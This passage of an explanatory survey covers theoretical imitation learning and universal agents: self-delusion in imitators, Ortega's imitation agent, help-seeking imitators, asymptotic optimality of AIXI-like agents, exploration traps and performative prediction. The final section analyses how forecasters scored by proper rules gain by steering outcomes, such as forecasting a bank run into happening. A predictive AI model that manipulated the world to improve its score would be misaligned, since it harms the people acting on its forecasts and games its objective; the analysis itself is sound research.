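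Later work has mostly tested the conditions. According to *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025), the dependence on T returns for log loss when no candidate matches the demonstrator exactly, a realistic worry whenever a small model copies a large one. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) found that consulting the demonstrator helps in this case, because the learner then only has to represent how well the demonstrator would do from each situation, which can be simpler than representing what the demonstrator does. Their method gained most when the learner's network was much less expressive than the demonstrator's. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) shows that consulting also helps if the demonstrator's feedback is noisy, since a learner that asks about single situations can avoid learning from recordings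 that have gone wrong throughout.

Continuous actions are the worst case for imitation. A learner copying a steering angle will never match it exactly, so counting runs without deviations is useless. If the system enlarges every deviation by 10% per step, an error of 0.001 grows to about 14 in 100 steps. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that for broad classes of methods the error can grow exponentially with T, however long the demonstrations are. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) concludes that a different learning procedure will not remove the problem, and instead changes how the learner acts and which data it gets.

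### One's own actions are not evidence

So far the learner has seen everything that the demonstrator saw. Suppose now that the ten-digit lock's code changes at random every evening and appears on a label that only the owner can read. A film of many evenings shows the owner entering the code and the door opening, but not the label. A predictor trained on the film correctly gives each code a probability of 1/1,024 before the owner enters one, and then correctly predicts with certainty that the door will open.

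Then the learner takes over and picks a code by sampling from its forecast. If it treats this code as it would treat one entered by the owner, it concludes that the label must show the same code and is certain that the door will open. The true probability is 1/1,024. More film would not correct this mistake, because the owner's codes do match the label.

The mistake lies in how the learner updates its beliefs about the label:

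- Conditioning on the entry: P(label | entry) is proportional to P(label) × P(entry | label).
- Intervening: P(label | do(entry)) = P(label).

Conditioning on the owner's entry is correct, because the label caused it. The learner's own entry is an intervention, meaning a variable set from outside, and is written with "do". The learner chose its code without seeing the label, so the factor P(entry | label) does not apply, and each code keeps its probability of 1/1,024. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls the error of conditioning on one's own actions a self-delusion and illustrates it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The paper concludes that an agent can learn from the effects of its actions but not from the actions themselves. Hutter's mixture ξ avoids the error because it assigns no probabilities to the agent's actions.

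A delusion can survive contrary evidence when an imitator treats its own actions as the expert's. Ortega and colleagues describe a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. An imitator starts out giving each arm a 20% chance of being the best, then pulls arm 3 and gets nothing. If it counts only the outcome, its belief that arm 3 is the best falls to 8%. If it also counts its own pull as if the expert had made it, that belief rises to 33%, because the pull multiplies the odds of arm 3 against any other arm by six and the failure divides them by three. Each further failed pull of arm 3, counted the same way, doubles those odds.

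In one of their sample runs, an imitator of this kind pulled arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and collected five rewards. Another imitator settled on a different wrong arm, and a third found the best one by chance. In all three sample runs with interventions, the agent ended up pulling mostly the best arm. Six runs are too few to establish this pattern, but the arithmetic explains it.

The same thing can happen to a language model that makes up a fast-food menu and then treats its own sentence as evidence of what is on sale. The damage is small if the observations soon reveal what the demonstrator knew. In the lock example, there would be no damage if the learner could read the label.

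Ortega and colleagues also propose a remedy. During training, the learner acts, and the demonstrator then reveals what the right action would have been. The learner's loss depends on the probability it gave to that action, not on the action it took. In the lock example, the learner would find that a code that has failed is never the right one, so it would learn to keep searching. The procedure resembles DAgger but has a different purpose. DAgger's advantage shrinks as the learner gets better at predicting the demonstrator, whereas a hidden label biases the learner however much data it has. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues considered it an open problem to learn such a policy from recordings alone.

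### One mixture over whole histories

*Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) builds a general agent on this rule. Unlike AIXI, this agent does not aim to maximize reward. Its mixture, again written M, contains programs that generate whole transcripts, including both the actions and the world's replies. The agent samples its next action from M's forecast. It updates each program's weight using only the probability that the program assigned to what the world wrote, and ignores the probabilities of its own actions. A demonstrator's actions count as evidence because they are part of what the world writes.

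However, two programs can agree about everything the world writes and still recommend different actions to the agent. Ortega solves this problem with a hidden coin flip. Whenever an action is due, the flip determines whether the agent or the world writes it, and the agent must make its forecast without knowing the result. If the world writes the action, the agent sees it and learns from it. If the agent writes it, the target is the action the world would have written.

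The proof bounds how far the agent's forecasts fall short of this target over its lifetime. Let μ be the program that generates the world, w its prior weight in M, and ρ the probability that the coin flip assigns an action to the agent.

1. For each action that is due, let Δ be the expected excess of M's log loss over μ's in forecasting what the world would write there. Δ depends on the history so far and not on the coin.
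2. By dominance, M's total excess log loss on everything the world writes is at most C = ln(1/w). The actions that the world writes are part of this, and the expected excess on the rest is never negative. The expected sum of Δ over the world's actions is therefore at most C.
3. Given the history, an action adds (1 − ρ)Δ to that sum on average, and ρΔ to the corresponding sum for the agent's actions. The second amount is ρ/(1 − ρ) times the first.
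4. If ρ/(1 − ρ) never exceeds r, the expected sum of Δ over the agent's actions is at most rC.

For a world with a description of 1,000 bits, C is 1,000 × ln 2, or about 693 nats, the unit of log loss with natural logarithms. If the agent writes nine out of ten actions, r is 9 and the limit is about 6,240 nats. The limit would be about 693 nats with a fair coin, and about 68,600 if the agent wrote 99 of every 100 actions. When the target is always a definite action, the same limits apply to the expected number of wrong actions, because if M gives the target action probability p, the agent chooses wrongly with probability 1 − p, which is at most −ln p.

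The bound does not depend on the length of the run, so errors do not compound as they do in the T²ε bound. This is because the agent keeps seeing the right action in histories it has helped to produce, including those that follow its mistakes, much as in DAgger.

### How much depends on the coin

Suppose a light goes on whenever it is the agent's turn. One program in the mixture copies the owner whether the light is on or off. Another copies the owner when the light is off but outputs 0000000000 when it is on. Both give the same probabilities to everything the world writes, so the ratio of their weights never changes. If the second program is ten bits longer, it keeps about a thousandth of the first's weight, and the agent follows it about once in 1,000 turns forever. The preference for short programs keeps the error rate low, but the total number of errors grows without limit.

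Such a light is hard to avoid. In ordinary imitation, the agent writes every action after the hand-over, so ρ is 1, r is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. Ortega also points out that transfer can fail if the coin depends on the action it hides. For example, if the owner takes over only on evenings with an easy code, the agent never sees what to do on other evenings.

The theorem also assumes that the world follows a single rule whose next output depends only on the transcript. The lock with the label violates this assumption. After the same ten digits, the door opens if the owner entered them and almost always stays shut if the agent did, and the label that explains the difference is not in the transcript. The agent avoids the delusion by not treating its own actions as evidence, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will match an owner who knows more.

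Even where the bound holds, it measures how far the agent's actions are from those the world would have written. Those actions need not be good, and may include rattling the door. The bound also counts a fatal action as one mistake. If a lock jams after one wrong code, the agent may make that mistake before it has seen a demonstration, and from then on it only has to match what the owner would do at a jammed lock. Ortega states that the results guarantee neither high reward nor safety.

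### Asking for help

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda proposed an imitator in 2021 that determines when to call the demonstrator. It keeps a list of the most plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any model on the list gives it. These probabilities usually add to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator calls the demonstrator to act. For example, if one model gives two codes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the imitator enters the first code with probability 0.2, enters the second with probability 0.1, and calls the demonstrator with probability 0.7. As the models come to agree, it calls the demonstrator less often.

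As long as the true model stays on the shortlist, the imitator never chooses an action by itself with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda use this to show that events that are very unlikely when the demonstrator acts remain unlikely when the imitator does. Ortega's bound lacks this protection. If the owner practically never jams the lock, a cautious imitator probably won't either, even though nobody resets the lock between attempts. Ortega's coin must keep giving the world a minimum share of the actions, whereas this imitator needs the demonstrator mostly at the beginning. But the demonstrator must be available whenever the imitator asks, and the imitator has to recognise its own uncertainty.

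The second requirement is the difficult one in practical systems. Robots that request help typically do so when an estimate passes a threshold, and *Physical AI* notes that this method is only as good as the estimates. When there is nobody to ask, an imitator may do better to stop. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) studies such selective imitation in environments that behave differently from the demonstrator's. It derives guarantees from recordings of both environments, without letting the learner practise in the new one.

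### Is the demonstrator a ceiling?

All these guarantees compare the learner with the demonstrator, and Foster and colleagues stress that the demonstrator need not be optimal. An exact imitator performs no better than its demonstrator. If the owner opens the door on 60% of evenings, an imitator with perfect forecasts that samples its actions from them also opens it on 60%. Further training on the same loss cannot raise this figure, because any change to the forecasts would make them less accurate.

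A learner can outperform the demonstrator by using the same forecasts differently. An owner who has a 5% chance of pressing each of the ten keys wrongly gets the whole code right about 60% of the time. A learner that enters the most probable key in each place, instead of sampling, will open the door every time. It can also combine demonstrators. Suppose one person knows the first five digits and guesses the rest, while another knows only the last five. Each opens the door once in 32 attempts, but at every place three-quarters of the keys they press are right, so the most common keys spell out the code. Both methods rely on errors cancelling out, so the learner will still get a digit wrong if the owner always makes the same mistake there.

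Ortega replies that a demonstrator can teach a method as well as particular actions. He proves that his agent can learn any computable rule that connects problems with answers, including a rule that works out the action with the highest expected reward. The agent can then apply such a rule to problems that no one has demonstrated. This is a good answer to the claim that imitators can only repeat what they have seen. It is a weaker answer to the claim that an imitator's performance has a ceiling, because the world has to supply the rule's correct answers repeatedly while the agent learns it, and the agent then matches the rule without surpassing it.

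To go further, the learner needs information that the demonstrator did not provide. *Physical AI* points to learning from rewards where outcomes are easy to check. A lock is such a case because anyone can see whether the door is open. An imitator could start from the owner's habits, try variations and keep those that work. It would then have to explore, and it would lose something with each failed variation, as Hutter's agents do.

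## What can be guaranteed to a learner that acts

A guarantee that only compares an imitator with its demonstrator is of little use once the imitator tries to do better than the demonstrator. Solomonoff's predictor has a limit on its losses that depends only on the environment's complexity, but no agent that acts can have such a limit, because of environments like heaven and hell. A weaker guarantee is that the agent eventually acts as well as anyone could in the situation it has reached. Some agents have this guarantee, but AIXI does not.

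### Optimal in the long run

If an agent lives forever, many different policies collect an infinite total reward, so totals no longer separate good policies from bad ones. Theorists therefore discount later rewards. Under geometric discounting, a reward k cycles ahead counts γ^k as much as an immediate one, for some γ below 1. The value of a policy at cycle t is then the expected size of

(1 − γ) · (rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …)

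where the factor 1 − γ keeps the value between 0 and 1 if the rewards are. With γ = 0.99, the next 459 cycles carry 99% of the weight. The number of cycles that carry nearly all of it is the agent's effective horizon.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, take the history that the agent has reached and subtract the value of its policy from the highest value that any policy could have from there. An agent is asymptotically optimal if this gap disappears in every environment of a given class. There are three main versions:

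- **Strong asymptotic optimality:** with probability one, the gap tends to zero.
- **Asymptotic optimality in mean:** the expected gap tends to zero.
- **Weak asymptotic optimality:** with probability one, the average of all the gaps so far tends to zero.

The strong version implies the other two, but neither of those implies the other. An agent that always picks the wrong action at cycles 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on makes only 20 mistakes in the first million cycles, so it is weakly optimal. It isn't optimal in mean, because it is certain to make a mistake at each of those cycles. An agent that is optimal in mean can keep making mistakes forever, as long as their probability tends to zero.

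All three versions are much weaker than Solomonoff's standard, because an agent could act at random for its first billion cycles and still satisfy any of them. Lattimore and Hutter also point out that an agent trapped in a state where reward is always low counts as optimal, because no policy could do better from there.

Hutter proved that no other predictor does at least as well as the mixture in every environment and better in at least one. He proved the same for AIXI, but for action the result doesn't set AIXI apart from other policies. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016), a doctoral thesis, shows that every policy has this property, including one that never does anything. Take any policy and a second policy that acts differently after some history. There is a computable environment that produces exactly this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent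 acts as the first policy would and 0 forever if it doesn't. The second policy does worse there, so it cannot do at least as well everywhere.

### Why AIXI stops exploring

Hutter had conjectured that AIXI is weakly optimal in all computable environments. Laurent Orseau refuted this in 2010. His argument, as Leike presents it, uses an environment with two keys. The first always gives a reward of 1/2. The second sends the agent down a corridor that gives no reward and eventually leads back to the keys. The corridor gets longer over time, so that one entered at cycle t covers all but a fraction 1/t of the discounted weight of future rewards. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the corridor is 688 cycles long at cycle 1,000 and 1,375 at cycle 1,000,000.

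1. Suppose AIXI went on entering the corridor forever. Each time, the true value of its policy would be at most 1/t, which tends to zero.
2. AIXI's forecasts converge along the path it takes, so its estimate of its own value at these moments would also tend to zero.
3. But this estimate has a lower limit. The true environment never makes a wrong forecast, so its weight never falls below its prior w. An agent can get 1/2 per cycle there, so AIXI must value its best plan at w/2 or more.
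4. The estimate cannot both tend to zero and stay above w/2, so AIXI enters the corridor only finitely often.

A second environment is identical until AIXI has given up on the corridor, after which the second key pays 1 every time. AIXI never discovers this, so it keeps collecting 1/2 per cycle and the gap stays at 1/2 forever.

Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". The proof holds for any prior that gives both environments some weight. AIXI may still be planning well given its prior, since a change of this kind may be so improbable that looking for it would lower expected reward. But an agent that is optimal for its prior can be wrong forever about the world it is in.

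### The dogmatic prior

In 2015, Leike and Hutter showed that the prior can do far more damage than this. They constructed a prior under which AIXI follows a given computable policy, however bad, as long as it expects more than a tiny reward from doing so. The construction needs only a reweighting of the environments:

1. Choose the policy π and a small number ε.
2. Give each environment ν a double that behaves exactly like ν as long as the agent follows π, but pays 0 forever once the agent does anything else.
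3. Let ξ be the original mixture and ρ the same mixture with every environment replaced by its double. The dogmatic mixture is ε · ξ + (1 − ε) · ρ.

ξ and ρ give the same probabilities to everything the agent sees while it follows π, so their relative weights don't change. If the agent deviates, only ξ allows any further reward, and rewards never exceed 1, so deviating is worth at most ε. The agent therefore stays with π whenever it expects more than ε from following it.

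For the ten-digit lock, let π be the policy of always pressing the button that gives a reward of 0.01, and let ε be 0.001. The agent is 99.9% sure that touching the keypad would end all rewards, so an attempt to open the lock is worth at most 0.001 to it, less than the 0.01 it expects from the button. It therefore never tries a code, however long it has.

The same trick hardly affects Solomonoff's predictor. Mixing M with any other forecaster, with a weight of 0.001 on M, raises the total log loss by at most about ten bits, because log₂ 1,000 is just under 10. For a deterministic sequence, the limit on mistakes also rises by about ten. In prediction, a misleading hypothesis loses weight every time it fails, but the agent at the lock, like the one that never pressed B, avoids the only test that could refute its hypothesis.

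The dogmatic machine can run any program written for the original machine if a ten-bit prefix is added. For M, changing the machine therefore makes a difference of at most a constant. Leike concludes that nothing similar can hold for AIXI.

This also affects Hutter's attempt to treat prediction as a special case of action. Suppose π predicts every third bit correctly and gets the others wrong. AIXI with the corresponding dogmatic prior then gets a third of the bits right, fewer than the half expected from tossing a coin. Hutter's bound of order 2^K(μ) mistakes avoids this problem only because it assumes that the agent looks one cycle ahead, so a later hell does not affect its choices.

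Ruling out such a prior on principle requires a definition of a natural machine, and none exists, even if nobody would choose that prior in practice. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, and found that the ranking he wanted does not exist. Requiring short translations to and from some reference machine only moves the problem to choosing that machine. Leike therefore regards AIXI as a theory of intelligence relative to a prior. Even a better prior wouldn't answer Orseau's argument.

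A smaller class of environments can help. Suppose the mixture contains only environments with finitely many situations, where the agent can always get from any situation to any other, and where what happens next depends only on the present situation and action. Hutter proved that the Bayesian agent is then strongly optimal, provided that its effective horizon keeps growing. Fully exploring such an environment takes a fixed time, so the reward lost by exploring becomes negligible as the horizon grows.

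### What any agent could achieve

Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal for the class of all computable deterministic environments, under any computable discounting. In their example, the action *up* gives a reward of 1/2 and the action *down* gives none. With γ = 0.99, pressing *down* 29 times in a row lowers the value from 0.5 to about 0.37. A strongly optimal policy can therefore do this only finitely often, and since the policy is deterministic, there is a fixed cycle T after which it never does so again. A second environment is identical except that after cycle T, the 29th *down* in a row and every further one give a reward of 1. Pressing *down* from then on has a value of about 0.75, while the policy never gets more than 0.5.

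The argument depends on T. A random policy might press *down* at cycle t with probability t^(−1/29), independently each time. This probability tends to zero, so the value tends to 1/2. But the chance of 29 presses in a row is about 1/t, and the sum of 1/t over all cycles is infinite, so such runs keep occurring and no safe T exists. The drawback is that exploration dies out so slowly that after a trillion cycles the policy still presses *down* 39% of the time.

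Some deterministic policies are weakly optimal under geometric discounting, but none of them is computable. For any computable policy, one can write an environment that runs a copy of it and gives a reward of 1 for every action except the one the policy chooses, much as Putnam's sequence is built to differ from a predictor's predictions.

How far ahead the agent looks also matters. If a reward at cycle k has weight 1/(k(k + 1)), the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age. At cycle 1,000, half of the remaining weight lies in the next 1,000 cycles. To find out whether a long detour leads to more reward, the agent has to spend a fixed fraction of its age on it. If it keeps doing this, its average loss never shrinks to zero, and if it stops, it may miss a detour that would have led to more reward. Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy is even weakly optimal under this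 discounting.

### Exploring on purpose

Several agents achieve what AIXI cannot by exploring more than their expected reward justifies. One of the simplest methods is Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for choosing between options with unknown payoffs. The version that Leike analyses runs as follows:

1. The agent draws one environment at random, with probabilities equal to the current posteriors.
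2. For one effective horizon, it follows the policy that would be best if that environment were the true one.
3. It updates the posteriors and draws again.

In environments without chance, this works because the true environment never loses its weight, so the agent keeps drawing it. If the agent draws an environment that overstates the achievable reward, it earns less than expected and rules that environment out. An environment that understates the achievable reward may remain possible after being drawn, but the agent rules it out when it draws a better one and earns more than the first allows. Leike proves with a different argument that Thompson sampling is optimal in mean in all computable environments, including those with chance, under any discounting.

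Thompson sampling also escapes the dogmatic prior. With ε = 0.001, about one draw in 1,000 comes from the original mixture, and eventually such a draw sends the agent to the keypad. If the button still gives reward afterwards, that refutes the dogma. With a horizon of 459 cycles, 1,000 draws take about 459,000 cycles.

Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal, because once it has started a detour that is optimal in the environment it sampled, it continues even when turning back would be better. Leike leaves open whether it is weakly optimal.

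BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore introduced, explores when the information it could expect to gain within its horizon exceeds a threshold. Information is measured by the fall in its uncertainty about the environment. When it explores, it gathers as much information as it can for one horizon. Otherwise it acts like AIXI for one cycle. The threshold slowly falls to zero. At the lock, 1,024 equally likely codes amount to ten bits of uncertainty, and a single entry is expected to remove about 0.011 bits. Once the threshold is lower than that, BayesExp will try codes however much reward the button gives. Exploration becomes rare because the total uncertainty is finite. BayesExp is weakly optimal if its horizon grows more slowly than its age.

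Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, showed that an agent called Inq, short for "inquisitive", is strongly asymptotically optimal if its horizon is bounded. Inq explores at random, with a higher probability when it expects to gain more information, so the result about deterministic policies doesn't apply to it. An agent can also act as if the most favourable plausible environment were the true one. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) shows that this is enough for asymptotic optimality when the class of environments is finite or compact.

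None of these theorems limits the reward lost during exploration. Suppose, in a variation on one of Leike's examples, that pressing the button gives a reward of 0.99 per cycle and the open lock gives 1. Trying codes then lowers the expected discounted reward, so AIXI with equal priors for the codes keeps pressing the button. Thompson sampling tries codes until it finds the right one. Even if it draws again after every failure, it fails about 512 times on average and loses about 506 in rewards. At a gain of 0.01 per cycle, it needs more than 50,000 cycles to recover this loss. With γ = 0.99, those later gains are discounted to almost nothing at the start.

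### Exploration that destroys the explorer

The harm can also be permanent. Leike writes, "Either the agent gets caught in a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal." An action that looks like a trap may lead to a treasure in another computable environment that has looked the same so far, and the agent has to try the action to be optimal in that environment too.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved this formally in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They call an event accessible infinitely often if there is a recognisable kind of situation that keeps recurring, and in which following some computable course of action for a fixed number of cycles would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. For a strongly optimal agent, every event will, with probability one, either happen or stop being accessible. This includes the agent's destruction,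 which could mean that all later rewards are 0 or that its actions no longer have any effect.

They first show that the agent has to try everything infinitely often. Suppose the keypad has a third key, and each press of it has a 1% chance of destroying the agent. However many times the key has brought nothing good, there is an environment in which the next press leads to maximal rewards forever, so the agent can never permanently stop pressing it. Its chance of surviving 459 presses is below 1%, and its chance of survival tends to zero as the presses continue.

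The theorem assumes that the agent isn't already on course to receive near-maximal rewards forever, since it would then have no reason to look for anything better. Cohen and colleagues note that the result holds even without this assumption for the existing asymptotically optimal agents, including Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq.

The conclusion allows the agent to survive if somebody removes the dangerous key and so makes destruction inaccessible. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated. They argue that the loss is large for an advanced agent in the real world, where almost any useful ability could also be used for self-destruction, though they admit that the word wouldn't suit a chess program. The theorem proves that the agent's own caution will not protect it. It doesn't prove that a curious agent in a well-guarded environment will die, because it leaves open whether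 the agent will be destroyed or incapacitated.

### A mentor or a way back

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing optimality with a lower standard. Their agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor, who can choose actions on its behalf. The more information Mentee expects from letting the mentor act for a while, the more likely it is to do so. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers to the mentor tends to zero. Unlike the imitator that asks for help, which stays close to its demonstrator's behaviour, Mentee pursues rewards and may outperform its mentor. It outperformed both its mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents in a simple simulated environment with irreversible mistakes and a weak mentor. But no theorem guarantees that it will find rewards the mentor never looks for, and its exploration is only as safe as the mentor.

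The alternative is to assume that mistakes can be repaired. Suppose one agent behaves as badly as possible until cycle t and perfectly afterwards, while another behaves perfectly throughout. Leike calls the environment recoverable if the difference between their expected values from t on tends to zero as t grows. Whether this holds depends on the horizon as well as the environment. If returning from a wrong turn takes ten cycles without reward, an agent with γ = 0.99 loses about 10% of its value, however large t is. If the horizon keeps growing, the loss from those ten cycles eventually becomes negligible.

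In recoverable environments, optimality in mean implies the more useful guarantee that an agent's regret, the reward it loses compared with an informed agent, grows more slowly than its age. Its average loss per cycle therefore tends to zero. This requires that the discounting give every reward a positive weight and never weight a later reward more than an earlier one, and that the horizon grow more slowly than the agent's age. Thompson sampling thus achieves vanishing average regret in these environments, which no agent can do in heaven and hell. Solomonoff's bound on the excess errors likewise implies that the average excess error in prediction tends to zero, but unlike Leike's theorem, it also gives a number for every sequence length.

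Much of reinforcement learning similarly assumes that every situation can be reached from every other. Cohen and colleagues warn that an algorithm built on this assumption may fail catastrophically when it is false, because the algorithm is designed as if every mistake could be reversed. Exploring as if recovery were always possible is the wrong policy for a lock that jams.

### How far from computable

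Acting looks harder than predicting on almost every count so far. Computability is a partial exception. The arithmetical hierarchy ranks problems by how far they lie beyond the reach of an ordinary computer, and three levels matter here:

- **Computable:** a program produces the answer, to any desired precision, and stops.
- **Limit computable:** a program keeps revising its answer and eventually stays as close to the truth as one likes, but nobody can tell when it has got there.
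- **Beyond limit computable:** even endless revision fails without a halting oracle, an imaginary device that answers whether any given program ever stops.

Leike places the forecasts of M and the agents on this scale:

| | Exactly | To within a fixed margin |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy in a known computable environment | Limit computable | Computable |
| Forecasts of M | Limit computable | Limit computable |
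| AIXI | Beyond limit computable | Limit computable |
| BayesExp | No limit-computable method known | Limit computable |

AIXI is further from computable than M because of ties. Suppose the estimated values of two actions are 0.5000 and 0.5001 and keep changing as the computer runs more programs. They may end up equal or slightly apart, and the preferred action may switch forever. An agent that accepts any action within 0.01 of the best can ignore such differences, so its actions are no further from computable than M's forecasts. Leike also constructs a limit-computable agent, based on BayesExp, that is weakly optimal.

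The hierarchy does not measure running time, so it leaves out the computation needed to look ahead. It does show that AIXI's failures do not come from a higher degree of incomputability. Even with unlimited computing power, AIXI would still fail by Orseau's argument and under the dogmatic prior.

### An agent that forecasts only its own returns

All the agents so far calculate with hypotheses about the environment. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes an agent, AIQI, that instead forecasts only the return of each available action. The return is the discounted reward AIQI will collect over a fixed number of cycles if it takes that action and then acts as usual. AIQI usually takes the action with the highest expected return, but with a small, constant probability it acts at random.

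The agent learns the true return only after those cycles have passed, so AIQI rotates among many separate mixtures of return forecasters. By the time a mixture is used again, the return it last forecast is known.

Kim and Lee prove that AIQI is strongly optimal up to a margin ε, meaning that with probability one the gap eventually stays below any number greater than ε. They assume geometric discounting and finitely many actions, observations and rewards. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the following settings are sufficient:

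- a random action once in 10,000 cycles
- returns over 917 cycles, rounded to 10,000 levels
- 1,307 mixtures in rotation

AIQI's random actions solve the problem of off-path forecasts. They give every possible detour some probability, so forecasts that are accurate on AIQI's own path must also become accurate for detours. The proof requires this accuracy for detours of up to 391 cycles. With two actions, the guaranteed probability of a particular detour of that length is only about 10^(−1,682), so the theorem guarantees success in the limit but not within any practical length of time. Constant exploration also leaves a margin and offers no protection from traps. If one of two keys destroys the agent, AIQI will press it within 20,000 cycles on average, after which the agent meets the theorem's definition of optimal.

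Kim and Lee also prove that AIQI's expected reward under AIXI's mixture ξ eventually comes within ε of the best possible. This holds for histories that AIQI itself produces. If another policy produced the history, AIQI learns the value of actions for an agent that continues to follow that policy, and their value may differ for a better agent. AIXI succeeds in some of these cases where AIQI fails.

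The main assumption, known as a grain of truth, is that each mixture includes the true probabilities of AIQI's returns for every environment in the class. This is a strong demand because those returns depend on AIQI's actions, which depend on its forecasts, so a list of all computable forecasters may not contain the right one. Kim and Lee point to a known solution, a reflective oracle, which is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult it. It answers at random when any definite answer would make itself false. Leike had shown that such an oracle can be limit computable. Solomonoff did not need such an oracle because his predictor's forecasts had no effect on the sequence.

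## Predictions that change what they predict

A learner's forecasts do not affect a display that repeats a code, but people who read a forecast often act on it. A forecast of heavy traffic sends drivers onto other roads, and a forecast of inflation changes what people buy. A predictor can therefore influence its later inputs even if it only predicts.

Solomonoff's convergence proof fails here at its first step, because dominance is guaranteed only for computable sources. If μ responds to M's forecasts, its behaviour depends on numbers that no program can compute, so μ need not be on the list, and K(μ) may be undefined. Unlike Putnam's contrary program, a source that receives M's forecasts doesn't have to compute them, so it can produce whichever symbol M assigns the lower probability.

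Sterkenburg's guarantee for arbitrary sequences still holds, but it applies only to the sequence that actually occurs, which M's forecasts helped to produce. If people had heard another predictor's forecasts instead, they might have produced a different sequence, and the guarantee does not compare M's performance on the actual sequence with the other predictor's performance on that one.

### Forecasts that agree with their own effects

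Suppose a website announces a probability p that a concert will sell out. Suppose also that readers treat a high figure as a recommendation, which makes the true probability 0.2 + 0.5p. Announcing 0.2 makes it 0.3, and announcing 0.8 makes it 0.6. A forecast is self-consistent if it is still correct after people have heard it. Here that means p = 0.2 + 0.5p, so the only self-consistent forecast is 0.4.

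Suppose a newspaper forecasts the probability of a bank run, in which customers rush to withdraw their money. The probability of a run is 0.3 after any forecast below 0.5, and 0.9 otherwise. Forecasts of 0.3 and 0.9 are both self-consistent, and knowing exactly how customers react does not help the newspaper choose between them.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call such forecasts fixed points. At least one exists if the true probability depends continuously on the forecast. Exactly one exists if any change in the forecast changes the true probability by at most some fixed fraction of the change in the forecast. In the concert example, that fraction is one half.

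If the response to a forecast changes abruptly at some threshold, there may be no self-consistent forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Many infections are certain unless officials impose social distancing, which always prevents them. Officials impose it if the forecast probability of many infections is above 1/2. Any forecast above 1/2 therefore makes the true probability 0, and any other forecast makes it 1.

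### What a good score rewards

Log loss and squared error are proper scoring rules, so a forecaster who cannot influence the event gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. The expected log loss is the uncertainty of the event itself plus an excess that depends on how far the forecast is from the true probability. In Solomonoff's setting, the uncertainty is the same for every forecaster, so only the excess matters. A forecaster who can influence the event can also reduce the uncertainty by making the event more predictable.

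At the bank, both self-consistent forecasts have an excess of zero. The expected log loss is 0.611 nats for a forecast of 0.3 and 0.325 for a forecast of 0.9, because an event with a probability of 0.9 is easier to predict than one with a probability of 0.3. A forecaster who wants the lowest expected loss will therefore announce 0.9 and probably cause a run.

For the concert, the forecast with the best expected score is incorrect. The correct forecast, 0.4, has an expected log loss of 0.673. Announcing 0.18 makes the true probability 0.29. The error in this forecast adds 0.036 to the expected loss, but the lower uncertainty about the outcome subtracts 0.071, for a total of 0.638. Under squared error, the best forecast is even less accurate. The expected loss from announcing p is 0.2 + 0.1p, which is lowest at p = 0, where the true probability of selling out is 0.2.

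Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this is typical. For a response drawn at random from a broad family of smooth functions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never self-consistent, except possibly when it gives some outcome a probability of zero. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecast was an average straight-line distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) likewise finds that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world.

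For events with two outcomes and a known limit on the forecaster's influence, Oesterheld and colleagues can design a scoring rule that makes the error arbitrarily small. But the rule must then penalise the same error vastly more at some probabilities than at others, and it would still favour one of the bank's two self-consistent forecasts. They prove that with three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

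Boeken and colleagues propose scoring a forecast only by its estimated distance from the probabilities it brings about. For example, suppose the same forecast p applies to two independent concerts, and let y₁ and y₂ each be 1 if that concert sells out and 0 if it doesn't. If each concert sells out with probability q given the forecast, the product (p − y₁)(p − y₂) averages (p − q)², which is zero only for a self-consistent forecast. A forecaster who minimizes this average announces 0.4 for the concerts and has no reason to prefer 0.9 to 0.3 for the bank.

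### Retraining until nothing changes

Developers often retrain a model when the data change. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, analyse this practice and call predictions performative if they influence what they predict. In one of their examples, a bank charges a high interest rate to a borrower it considers risky, which makes the borrower more likely to default.

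Let θ stand for the settings of a model and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using it. The performative risk of θ is its expected loss on data from D(θ). There are two ways to call a model good:

- **Performatively optimal:** no other model has a lower performative risk, when each is judged on the data that it brings about itself.
- **Performatively stable:** no other model has a lower expected loss on D(θ), so training again on data from D(θ) gives θ back.

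In the concert example, a forecast of 0.4 is stable, while the optimal forecast is 0.18 under log loss and 0 under squared error. With a proper scoring rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the self-consistent ones.

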